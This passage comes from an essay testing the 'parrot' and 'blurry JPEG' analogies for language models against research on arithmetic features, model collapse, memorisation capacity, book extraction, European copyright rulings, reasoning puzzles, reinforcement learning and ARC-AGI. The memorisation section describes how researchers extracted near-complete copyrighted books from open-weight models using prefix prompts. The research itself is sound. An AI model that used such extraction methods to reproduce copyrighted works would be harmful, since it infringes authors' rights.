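The model also uses the rule in places that don't look like arithmetic. The feature for adding 6 and 9 was active in a table of astronomical observations, where an observation started at minute 6 and the earlier ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the next number was likely to be 45. It was also active in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began around 1960, so a volume's year is its number plus 1959, and 36 plus 59 gives 95. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998.

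In the *Polymer* reference, the model did addition without being asked to, while predicting the next token in a list of citations. A model that can add does not need to memorise the year of every volume, so this is good evidence for Somers's view that the pressure to compress can lead a model to learn arithmetic. The addition is also hard to describe as rewording something on the Web.

This is still not the textbook method, and it would not work by itself for long numbers, because the approximate calculation has to be within about 5 of the right total. That is easy near 92 and very hard near 92,000. This may be one reason why models that answer immediately get worse as the numbers get longer, though Lindsey and colleagues did not test that.

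When they also asked the model how it had got 95, it replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1, and then added the tens. Chiang said GPT-3 could not use this explanation, and Claude 3.5 Haiku was not using it either. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums by imitating people's explanations, but had to develop its own method for doing them. Chiang's comparison fits the model's explanation, which came from the Web and was false in this case, much better than it fits the calculation.

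### Photocopies of photocopies

Chiang's other test concerns training data. Saving a JPEG repeatedly makes it worse, because every save loses some information. He predicted that OpenAI would try hard to keep ChatGPT's text out of GPT-4's training data, and wrote that this would support his comparison. OpenAI has not published what GPT-4 was trained on. Chiang also wrote that the comparison would no longer apply once models start "producing output that's as good as their input", which he suspected would take a major breakthrough.

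The best-known experiment on the question seemed to confirm Chiang's fears. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia articles and had it write a new collection of the same size. They fine-tuned the next model on that collection, and repeated this for several generations. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among. It worsened from 20 to 28, so each token of real text would take about half a bit more to store.

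The output also became strange. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model continued with a list of jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. Shumailov and colleagues call this process model collapse.

When each language model is trained on the previous model's output, rare things are lost first. Suppose that one sentence in a million mentions a certain bird, and that each generation writes a million sentences. There is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the bird, in which case the next model has no way to learn about it. Such losses are permanent and add up until, in theory, every generation writes the same thing.

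Model collapse would happen without new data even if each model learned its training data perfectly, because any finite sample leaves something out. Shumailov and colleagues prove this for a simple case. Model collapse is therefore not evidence that language models blur what they learn.

When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original text in each generation, the damage was minor. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, went further and kept everything. They argue that this is more realistic, since people don't delete the existing Web whenever a new model comes out. They trained small models on short children's stories, had each model write as many new stories, and either replaced the old stories with the new ones or kept both. Each model was worse than the last when the old stories were replaced, but when they were kept, the later models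 did as well as the first or slightly better.

They also proved a version of this for a much simpler kind of model, which fits a straight-line relationship to data. The error after n generations grows in proportion to:

- replacing the data: 1 + 1 + 1 + … = n
- accumulating it: 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n², which never exceeds 1.65

After 100 generations, the error is 100 times as large with replacement, but less than 1.65 times as large with accumulation. Discarding the real data but generating a larger collection each time gives an error between these two, which still grows without limit, though slowly. So more text helps, but keeping the original is what prevents collapse.

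Results from other work are mixed. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* warns that even a very small share of generated text can trigger a collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that image models lost some details, such as people's glasses, even when the data accumulated. But *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* gives a mathematical model in which generations trained on each other's output settle into a stable, well-organised language.

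These experiments test whether generated text does harm, whereas Chiang asked whether it is good enough to learn from. The children's stories used as "original" data in one experiment are relevant to his question. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote them, and models with a thousandth of GPT-3's parameters or fewer learned to write simple, coherent English from them.

Developers now train models on generated text deliberately. Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own answers, and DeepSeek collected about 800,000 examples, most of them written by its own models, to fine-tune smaller models from other companies. Generated text also gets into pretraining by accident, since developers collect so much of the Web. Meta trained the first Llama on 1.4 trillion tokens and the third on 15 trillion, and Gerstgrasser and colleagues presume that some of this text was machine-written. Developers seldom disclose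 how much pretraining text is generated, so outsiders can't say what share of a 2026 model's came from other models.

Saving a JPEG again does not sharpen it, but DeepSeek's model improved because the checking program's rewards added information that the model did not have. Chiang could reply that the improvement came from the checker, and that the unselected output was still worse than the input. That is a fair description of the method, but his condition was that models produce text good enough to train new ones, and in mathematics and programming they do.

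The condition is harder to judge for essays and fiction, where no program can check the result. "Blurry copy" may still be a reasonable description of the models' prose, since Lu and colleagues could rebuild more of it from snippets on the Web than they could of professional authors' writing.

### When the original is still available

Chiang ends his essay by asking what use a blurry copy is to people who still have the Web. Many chatbots now search the Web before they answer and link to the pages they used, so their users get the blurry copy along with some of the original. In an interview with Julien Crockett, published as *Life Is More Than an Engineering Problem* (2025), Chiang kept his comparison and rejected this solution, saying that giving reliable tools to an unreliable program does not make the program reliable.

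How far this is true depends on the tool. An unreliable model with a proof checker can produce reliable proofs, but a search engine does not check what the model writes about the pages it finds. The model can misreport a page it has just retrieved, so a reader who wants to be sure has to open the link.

In the same interview, Chiang said that language models do not become capable of actual reasoning, and do no more of it than a telephone switchboard did. He based this partly on papers reporting diminishing returns from more data and computing power. The interview appeared on 19 January 2025, the day before DeepSeek released its reasoning model, and the gains that followed came largely from a different kind of training.

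Chiang makes a different argument in his most recent essay on the subject, *No, Artificial Intelligence Is Not Conscious* (June 2026), which objects to the way Anthropic writes about its model Claude. As Boing Boing's *Ted Chiang argues an LLM chatbot is as conscious as Microsoft Word* summarises it, a language model can write a conversation between Julius Caesar and Genghis Khan without bringing either of them to life, and the helpful chatbot that talks to a user is just as fictional. This argument may be right about consciousness, but it does not depend on the models being inaccurate or having copied the Web. A fictional character can still add 36 and 59 correctly if whoever writes its lines can add.

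## How much training text a model stores: measurements and court rulings

The parrot and JPEG analogies both suggest that a language model contains its training text in some form. Researchers can now estimate how much of that text a model stores, and judges in London and Munich have ruled on whether a model contains a copy.

### Telling memorisation from prediction

*Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) distinguishes memorisation, where the model's weights store a piece of training text, from extraction, where the model reproduces it. Extraction is the usual evidence of memorisation, but it can mislead. If a user types the first line of a Harry Potter novel and asks a chatbot to repeat it, the chatbot only copies the line from the prompt. A phrase like "two cups on the table" could come from a particular book or just be ordinary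 English. Researchers therefore usually require a match of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words.

Even a long match can have another explanation. A model that gives all 31 digits of 2 to the power of 100 may have memorised them or may have worked them out. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, use this example to argue that reproducing a text does not prove memorisation. They measure memorisation by compression instead, since a model that predicts a text better can store it in fewer bits. They compare the model with a reference model, which stands for general knowledge of the language:

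memorised bits = (bits needed with the reference model) − (bits needed with whichever model predicts the text better)

If the reference model needs 300 bits to encode a passage and the tested model needs 200, the tested model has memorised 100 bits of it. If both models can calculate 2 to the power of 100 equally well, the tested model has memorised none of the answer by this measure.

In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) still test for memorisation by extraction, but compare the results with those for similar text that the model has never seen. OLMo 2 correctly produced the next ten tokens for 7.5% of the Wikipedia passages in its training data. It did so about a quarter as often for passages that were not in the data, so roughly a quarter of the apparent memorisation was ordinary prediction. For 50 tokens from a book, chance matches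 are so rare that a continuation can count as memorised even if the model gives it a probability of only one in 10²¹, which means a model can store a passage that it will almost certainly never output.

### Filling a model with random text

To measure how much a model can store, Morris and colleagues trained small models on random sequences of 64 tokens. They drew each token from 2,048 equally likely options, so each token carries 11 bits of information and each sequence carries 704 bits. Because this data has no patterns to learn, a model can predict it better than chance only by memorising it.

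The models had the same design as GPT-2 and between 100,000 and 20 million parameters. They memorised small collections of sequences completely. With larger collections, the total amount memorised stopped rising at about 3.6 bits per parameter, and the model retained less of each sequence as more were added. A model with 6.9 million parameters could hold about 25 million bits, or some 35,000 sequences. Storing the parameters with twice the precision raised the average capacity only from 3.5 to 3.8 bits per parameter.

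Morris and colleagues call their estimate of 3.6 bits per parameter a lower bound, because better training might store more, but other estimates are lower. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) cites experiments that found 2 bits per parameter when the model saw each fact 1,000 times in training, and 1 bit when it saw each fact 100 times. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits from a variant of Morris and colleagues' experiment. In all these studies, capacity grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. Since developers repeat most of their training text far fewer than 100 times, 3.6 bits is probably too high for a real model.

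Morris and colleagues then used ordinary web text with all duplicates removed. Memorisation again rose until the model was full, but then it fell. The model's predictions of new text got worse as the amount of training text approached its capacity, then improved rapidly once the text exceeded it. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model without room for each passage has to share information between passages, and so learns patterns that also apply to new text. This is good evidence for James Somers's view that compression pushes models towards general rules.

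Extraction also declined as the training collection grew. After training on a very small collection, a model could continue every passage correctly from its first 32 tokens. After training on a large one, it correctly continued passages from the training data almost exactly as often as passages it had never seen. It still memorised some passages, most likely those with rare words. One model trained on mostly English text could reproduce an entire Japanese sequence from a single token.

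### One bit per page

These measurements allow a rough calculation for a real model. Meta trained a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. If a token takes about 4 bytes, as is typical for English:

- capacity: 8 billion × 3.6 bits = 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes
- training text: 15 trillion × 4 bytes = 60 terabytes
- ratio: about 1 to 17,000

The model can store one bit per 520 tokens of training text, or about one bit per page. This is far below the ratio of 1 to 100 Chiang imagined.

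The ratio depends on how one measures the text. Morris and colleagues put 15 trillion tokens at about 7 terabytes, which would make the ratio 1 to 1,900, but that is only half a byte per token, too little for plain text. One could also argue that capacity in bits should be compared with compressed text. If the whole collection compressed as well as Wikipedia did with Chinchilla, it would take up 5 terabytes, for a ratio of about 1 to 1,400.

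The capacity estimate is also extrapolated from much smaller models. But a model cannot hold more information than fits in its file, which is 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Even if the whole file stored text, it would be less than a three-hundredth the size of the compressed collection.

At 3.6 bits per parameter, GPT-3 had room for about 79 gigabytes, or a seventh of its training text. Small models can now store a far smaller share of theirs, because developers have since increased the amount of training text much faster than the size of these models.

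A small share can still include whole books. At one byte per character, 3.6 gigabytes can hold about 13,000 novels the length of *The Great Gatsby*. Researchers have to test a model on a particular book to find out whether it has stored that book.

### Books that models hold almost whole

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, looked for memorized text from 200 books in 14 models whose weights anyone can download. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that several developers are known to have used for training. The researchers chose half of the 200 at random. The other half included popular books, obscure ones and books by authors who were suing Meta.

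The researchers moved through each book ten characters at a time. At each position, they gave the model 50 tokens of the book and calculated the probability that it would produce exactly the next 50. That probability is the product of the individual tokens' probabilities, so it is normally tiny. Even if a model gives every token a probability of 90%, it produces all 50 only about 0.5% of the time. They counted a passage as extracted if the probability was at least 0.1%, and then calculated the share of the book's characters that fell within extracted passages.

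| Book | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 1 65B | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 2.6% | 34.8% | 96.3% | 58.2% |
| *The Great Gatsby* | 12.5% | 73.6% | 88.8% | 26.9% |
| *1984* | 16.2% | 67.3% | 81.2% | 30.6% |
| *The Alchemist* | 2.9% | 11.9% | 49.1% | 5.8% |
| *Beloved* | 0.5% | 1.9% | 12.5% | 1.6% |
| *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

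The number after each model's name is its size in billions of parameters. Llama 3.1 70B stored nearly all of the first Harry Potter book, and for 43% of the book it would produce the exact continuation at least half the time. The figure for *1984* understates how much of the novel the model stored, because the file also contained an editor's foreword and an appendix that the model had not stored.

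To check that these were not lucky guesses, the researchers tested Llama models on books published in 2025, after the models were trained. No passage reached the threshold except copyright notices and popular quotations. They also tested Phi 4, whose developers did not train it on whole copyrighted books. From one of the books, it could reproduce only widely copied quotations, including verses from the King James Bible.

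The researchers then tried to recover a whole book from Llama 3.1 70B. Given only "Mr. and Mrs. D" and some help at the chapter breaks, the model generated a nearly exact copy of the 304-page Harry Potter book. The copy scored 0.992, where 1 is a perfect match. Its formatting differed in places, a few lines were missing, and it had "Mom" instead of the British "Mum". *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports that researchers have also recovered whole books almost word for word from a commercial model.

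These are exceptions. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of randomly chosen passages from Books3, and most models stored almost nothing of most books. *Sandman Slim*, by Richard Kadrey, one of the writers suing Meta, is barely present in any of them. But the percentages are minimums. When the researchers gave Llama 3.1 70B 800 tokens of *Beloved* at a time instead of 50, the share they could extract rose from 12.5% to nearly 80%.

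Size and repetition explain part of this pattern. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) notes that models memorise more when they have more parameters and when the training data repeats a text more often. People quote famous books all over the Web, so a model may see the same passages many times. Morris and colleagues removed such duplicates, which is one reason their models retained so little of any passage from a large collection. But developers' choices of data and training must also matter, because Llama 1 and Qwen 2.5 are about the same size, yet one holds more of *The Great Gatsby* and the other holds more of Harry Potter.

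Cooper and colleagues, some of whom are legal scholars, conclude that both sides in American copyright cases oversimplify. Authors describe models as giant copying machines, and companies say models contain only statistical correlations. Their results make it difficult for authors to sue as a group, since a model may have stored one author's book and nothing of another's.

### Does the model contain a copy?

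Two European courts answered this question a week apart in November 2025, and they gave opposite answers.

The London case was about Stable Diffusion, an image generator. The photo agency Getty Images sued its developer, Stability AI, but accepted during the trial that there was no evidence of training in the United Kingdom. According to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)*, Getty therefore abandoned its claims about training and about the images the model produced. The main copyright question left was whether the model itself was an "infringing copy" that Stability AI had dealt in.

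Getty argued that training on its photographs was enough to make the weights an infringing copy. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected this on 4 November, holding that an infringing copy must have contained a copy at some point and that the weights never had. She called them "purely the product of the patterns and features" learnt in training, as quoted by IRIS Merlin, a European legal news service.

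In December she allowed Getty to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy". She said the point had "potentially far-reaching ramifications" for AI models and other software, Tobitt (2025) reported in Press Gazette. Hogan Lovells lists the appeal as pending.

The music rights organisation GEMA sued OpenAI in Munich over the lyrics of nine German songs, including Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer". It argued that GPT-4 and GPT-4o had stored the lyrics, and showed that ChatGPT reproduced large parts of them in reply to simple questions. According to a summary by the legal directory Chambers, OpenAI argued that the models reflect statistical patterns and do not store specific texts.

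On 11 November, the Munich Regional Court ruled mainly for GEMA. It found that the models contained the lyrics in a reproducible form, and that both this and the lyrics in ChatGPT's answers counted as reproduction under copyright law. German law allows copying for text and data mining, the analysis of large collections by computer. Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*, explains that the court applied this exception to preparing the training data but not to training the model. The court dismissed a separate claim that ChatGPT had violated the songwriters' personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to them. OpenAI's appeal is before the Higher Regional Court in Munich, according to the case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*.

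The two cases differed in law and in evidence. GEMA could point to particular lyrics in ChatGPT's answers, while Getty had dropped its claims about the images Stable Diffusion generated. Stable Diffusion may well store no copy of most of Getty's photographs, just as Llama stores almost nothing of *Sandman Slim*.

But what a model stores can be both "patterns and features" and "a copy". A JPEG file, too, contains only numbers, from which a program can rebuild a picture. The law firm Mills & Reeve describes the London ruling as allowing that a model's images may be nearly identical to its training images, although the model does not store them. This is hard to accept as an account of how models work. When Llama is given "Mr. and Mrs. D" and supplies the rest of a 304-page book, almost all of the information must come from its weights, because the prompt contains so little of it. A court can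 still decide that information stored this way is not a "copy" in the legal sense.

In July 2026 the Munich court ruled for GEMA against Suno, a company whose model generates music. The case involved six songs, and the court again found that memorisation in the model was reproduction. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the court likened the model to a JPEG or an MP3. The court used the comparison to explain how a model can still contain a song, whereas Chiang had used the JPEG to explain how a model loses the exact words of its training text.

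### Sharp in places

Llama 3.1 70B can quote most of *1984* exactly, 50 tokens at a time, and can reproduce Harry Potter with fewer errors than many hand-typed copies would have. Chiang was therefore wrong, for the most famous books, to say that someone looking for an exact quotation in a model's compressed copy of the Web would never find one.

The blurry JPEG analogy overstates how much a model keeps of most other text. A JPEG loses detail across the whole picture but still shows what the picture is of. One bit per page can't preserve even the gist of each page, so a model of this size cannot be a faint copy of everything it was trained on. From most pages it keeps only what they have in common with many others, such as grammar, widely repeated facts and ways of arguing. Chiang's comparison with a calculator, which replaces a long list of sums with a rule, describes this better than the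 JPEG in his title.

The parrot analogy has a similar problem, because a model that stitched its text together from sequences it had observed would need to store those sequences. It can easily store common phrases and some famous books, but it has no room for most of the longer passages in its training data. Bender calls the output of language models a remix, so when Llama recites Harry Potter almost word for word, it is more like a real parrot than her metaphor requires. But when a model writes several coherent pages on a subject that no famous book covers, it must be using patterns general enough to apply to text it has never seen. Those patterns could still be shallow, and we can't tell how deep they are by measuring how much a model stores.

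## Apple's 2025 puzzle experiments and the dispute over reasoning models

In June 2025, six researchers at Apple asked whether reasoning models can reason in new cases or depend on "different forms of pattern matching" (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025, *The Illusion of Thinking*). They gave the models bigger versions of familiar problems, which is one way to test whether a model has learned a method or only examples of it.

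Four of the six researchers had also worked on GSM-Symbolic, a 2024 study of school mathematics problems. Models got more of these problems wrong when the names and numbers were changed, and did much worse when the problems included an irrelevant detail, such as that some of the fruit was smaller than average. Newspapers covered the 2025 paper, and critics took it as proof that reasoning models were mere stochastic parrots, as Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) recount in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*.

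### Four puzzles of adjustable size

Shojaee and colleagues avoided relying on published mathematics tests because models may have seen the answers in training. A possible sign of this was that people did better on the 2025 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, than on the 2024 one, while models did worse. The 2024 problems may already have been in the models' training text.

The researchers therefore used four puzzles, stated the rules in the prompt, and varied the size.

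| Puzzle | Task | Moves needed |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move n disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one | 2ⁿ − 1 |
| Checker Jumping | Make n red and n blue checkers change places in a row with one empty space | (n + 1)² − 1 |
| River Crossing | Take n actors and their n agents across a river in a small boat, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there | 11 for three pairs |
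| Blocks World | Rearrange n blocks into a given stack, moving only the top block of a stack | Roughly proportional to n |

To move ten disks in the Tower of Hanoi, one moves the top nine to the spare peg, moves the largest disk, and then moves the nine onto it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one. Three disks need 7 moves, eight need 255 and ten need 1,023. The method is the same for any number of disks, so anyone who understands it can solve the puzzle at any size, given enough patience.

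The researchers compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended reasoning, and DeepSeek-R1 with its non-reasoning counterpart, V3. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini and a smaller DeepSeek model. They analysed 25 answers per model at each puzzle size, and allowed the Claude and DeepSeek models up to 64,000 tokens per answer. Each answer was a list of moves such as [3, 0, 2], which takes disk 3 from the first peg to the third. A simulator carried out the moves. It accepted solutions that were longer than necessary, but a single illegal move made the whole answer wrong.

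### Where accuracy collapsed

On small puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models often found the solution early and then went on to explore wrong ones. They did better than the ordinary models on medium-sized puzzles, but both kinds solved almost none of the large ones.

In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles and almost none with nine. The models used more reasoning tokens as the puzzles grew, then fewer just as the puzzles became too hard, although they had plenty of tokens left. The drop was largest in o3-mini.

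The researchers also wrote out the Tower of Hanoi algorithm in the prompt, so that the models only had to follow it. The models still failed at about the same puzzle size.

Success did not depend simply on the number of moves either. Claude could make about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi with ten disks, but in the river crossing with three pairs, which takes 11 moves, it made a mistake as early as the fourth move. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger river crossings are rare on the Web, so few appeared in the models' training data. This is the paper's best evidence for mimicry, since a model that had learned to plan should solve rare puzzles about as well as common ones. But the puzzles also differ in kind, because a simple rule determines every move in the Tower of Hanoi, while a river crossing requires trying different combinations of passengers.

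In *A knockout blow for LLMs?*, Marcus said the results confirmed his argument since 1998 that neural networks generalise within their training data and tend to break down outside it. He called it embarrassing that language models could not reliably solve a puzzle that an AI program solved in 1957 and that a bright, patient seven-year-old can learn.

Marcus also granted that many people fail with eight disks too. He answered that people invented computers for exactly such tasks, and that a general AI should combine human adaptability with a computer's reliability. This is a sensible standard for a product, but failing it doesn't show that a model is a mimic. Most people make slips in long, dull procedures, and nobody concludes that they are mimics. Mirzadeh told Marcus that the real problem was the models' failure to benefit from the algorithm, which showed that their process was "not logical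 and intelligent".

### The replies and the replications

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) blamed the design of the experiments. One objection was that some answers were too long for the token limit. At about 10 tokens per move, listing the moves takes some 10,000 tokens for ten disks and about 328,000 for 15 disks, five times the limit. In someone else's replication, a model had written that it would stop to avoid making the answer too long.

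The token limit can't explain a collapse at eight disks, where the list of moves takes only about 2,600 tokens. Lawsen concedes that the collapse comes well before the limit, and suggests that models end their output early. But that would leave a correct, unfinished list, whereas Shojaee and colleagues found wrong moves. With ten disks, the first error typically came within about 100 moves.

Later experiments support them on this point. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) repeated the Hanoi test with a limit of 30,000 tokens. No answer reached that limit, so token limits were not the main constraint. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write only a few moves at a time, starting each time from the current position, and it still struggled at around eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, struggling from four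 disks on, mostly because they made legal moves back and forth without making progress.

The scoring is more open to criticism. One wrong move spoils the whole answer, so small errors compound, as in LeCun's argument about long texts. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time would solve five disks 73% of the time, eight disks 8% of the time and ten disks almost never. A steady error rate can therefore look like a sudden collapse. Shojaee and colleagues reply that DeepSeek-R1 also collapsed when it always chose the most probable token. That removes random sampling, but the most probable token can still be wrong. The river crossing results are better evidence against this explanation, because small errors hardly add up over 11 moves.

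Lawsen's second objection was that some of the river crossings had no solution. Six or more pairs cannot all get across in a boat that holds three people, and the researchers were clearly wrong to count these cases as failures. The revised paper leaves them out, describing the problem as a change in the puzzle's dynamics, and points out that the models already failed with three pairs.

That defence held for the models Apple tested, but not for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues gave it only solvable crossings, and it had little difficulty with a two-seat boat, the kind Claude had failed with. It also took 100 pairs across in a four-seat boat, which needs nearly 200 moves. That solution is long but easy to find, because one pair can ferry the others over one pair at a time. The hardest crossings had four or five pairs and a three-seat boat, because few sequences of moves solve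 them. So the difficulty depended more on how much searching a puzzle required than on how many moves it took, and the failure with three pairs was not a limit of reasoning models in general.

Finally, Lawsen asked several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks. Most of the answers were correct and took fewer than 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen could afford only a small number of trials. Shojaee and colleagues object that the models had probably seen such programs in training. They compare using one to taking a calculus exam with software, which produces the answers without showing whether the student understands. They are right that a well-known program is weak evidence of reasoning, and the Tower of Hanoi is too familiar a puzzle to settle whether a model is copying. But someone who writes the program correctly and then slips while carrying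 out 255 moves by hand has not shown a lack of understanding either.

Willison thought the paper got far more attention than it deserved, and saw it as a more thorough version of the trick questions that language models often fail. Despite the replies, Marcus wrote in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper* that it still looked "basically correct" and that language models were suspect on anything but familiar problems. The replications support the first claim for 2025 models on long procedures, but the second still needs to be tested on unfamiliar problems.

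### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Another dispute is about where a reasoning model's abilities come from. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with versions that had gone through reinforcement learning. They let each model try a problem many times and counted it as solved if any attempt was right. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of solving it within k attempts is:

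1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that succeeds on 1% of attempts therefore has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts. The table gives the share of competition problems that Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, solved at different stages of training. None of these problems were in the training set.

| Stage | One attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% |
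| After 150 training steps | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| After 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| After 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Reinforcement learning nearly tripled the model's accuracy on a single attempt, but with 256 attempts the base model solved more problems. In another comparison, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME given enough attempts, and the trained model solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. Yue and colleagues conclude that this training helps a model find solutions it could already produce but does not give it new ones. However, they found new abilities after distillation, in which a model trains on a stronger model's solutions.

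The reason may be that DeepSeek's training method compares each answer with the others in its group, so a model learns nothing from a problem when all its attempts fail. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out the same gap and argues that a suitable sequence of problems can overcome it.

One objection is that a model given many attempts can guess the right answer. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts only answers with correct reasoning, and finds that reinforcement learning then helps however many attempts a model gets. Yue and colleagues had also checked for lucky guesses by reading the base model's correct answers to 25 school-level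 problems that it rarely solved. They found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. They found the same for five of six among the hardest AIME problems, which is encouraging, but the sample is very small.

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, found conditions under which reinforcement learning does add to what a model can solve. (This is Xiang Yue, not Yang Yue, the first author of the study above.) They trained small models from scratch on artificial arithmetic problems with two to ten operations, so they knew exactly what the models had seen. Reinforcement learning on problems of that length improved accuracy on a single attempt but not within 128 attempts. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the models could solve only occasionally, also made them better at longer problems, improving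 accuracy within 128 attempts by up to 42%. Training on much harder problems did not produce these gains.

Studies of larger models have mostly supported Yue and colleagues. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) compared 20 models with the reasoning models their developers had started from. Most of the improvement came from finishing within the token limit or from more reliably solving problems the starting model could already solve. Solving problems the starting model had got wrong in all eight attempts added at most 2.1 percentage points. Yang also notes a study reporting that prolonged training does widen the range of problems a model can solve.

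Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, ran a base model and its trained version side by side. They let the base model write the answer, but used the trained model's choice wherever the two disagreed about the most probable next token. Replacing only about 4% of the tokens recovered 90.5% of the trained model's improvement on AIME problems. Just making the base model start with "Alright" recovered 35%. Each replacement affects everything the base model writes afterwards, so a few can redirect a whole solution.

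*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found that a base model could solve, within 64 attempts, all 29 problems on which a short period of training had corrected its answers. It adds that longer training can modestly improve reasoning. The review *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) calls the debate unresolved and suggests that the effect depends on how close a problem is to the limit of what the base model can do. That seems the best reading of the evidence so far, though these experiments used models far smaller than the leading ones, and the results may not apply to models that companies train for much longer.

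These findings make reinforcement learning look superficial, but they don't clearly support the parrot analogy. If this training only draws out existing abilities, then pretraining must have produced them. A model trained mainly to predict text could already write valid solutions to hard problems, if only once in a hundred attempts. Some of those solutions may have been in its training text, but most probably were not.

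### Games without instructions

The AI researcher François Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests around puzzles that a model should not be able to answer from memory. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the model has to work out the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new one. The third version, launched in March 2026, consists of simple games with no stated rules or goal.

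OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on ARC-AGI-2 when Chollet and colleagues presented the benchmark in May 2025. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best 2026 entry in the ARC Prize, a competition for programs that run offline, scored 91.25% on ARC-AGI-2, up from 24.03% a year earlier. Scores rose even faster on ARC-AGI-3. When it launched, people could solve every game, while leading models scored under 1%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in November.

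Both Astra scores come from ARC Prize's standard setup, which lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. With a setup made for OpenAI's models, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described a similar effect with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. One setting let the model keep its previous reasoning, and the other condensed its history when it grew too long. With both settings on, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first.

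A low score is therefore poor evidence of mimicry, because a person who reasoned well but kept forgetting what they had already tried would also do badly at an unfamiliar game.

A high score is more informative. ARC Prize does not publish the games it uses for these scores, so a model can't have memorized the solutions from the Web. ARC Prize also found that GPT-6 Astra wrote itself a compact description of each game as it played. In one game it recorded which way a hub was facing and how long the mechanisms were, and worked out which control did what. Stitching together familiar phrases would not produce an accurate description of a game the model had just encountered.

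Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called the system impressive and found it "extraordinarily vindicating", because he had long campaigned for AI that builds symbolic models of the world. That claim is fair, but the result is awkward for his 2025 view that language models are suspect on anything unfamiliar. He now says the key question is how robust the ability is, and he expects many failures on open-ended tasks in the real world.

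Keeping the test games secret also doesn't stop developers from training models on thousands of similar ones. Scores rose from under 1% to 62.7% in about six months, and outsiders can't tell how much of the increase came from such training. A model trained this way would still have to work out each new game, but the type of game would be familiar. Marcus's argument about training data would then still hold in a weaker form. ARC-AGI-3's games were a new type when it launched, and the leading models failed the test, though the test setup may have been part of the reason. Open problems in mathematics are a stricter test because they have no known solutions to train on.

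## The mathematical proofs of 2026

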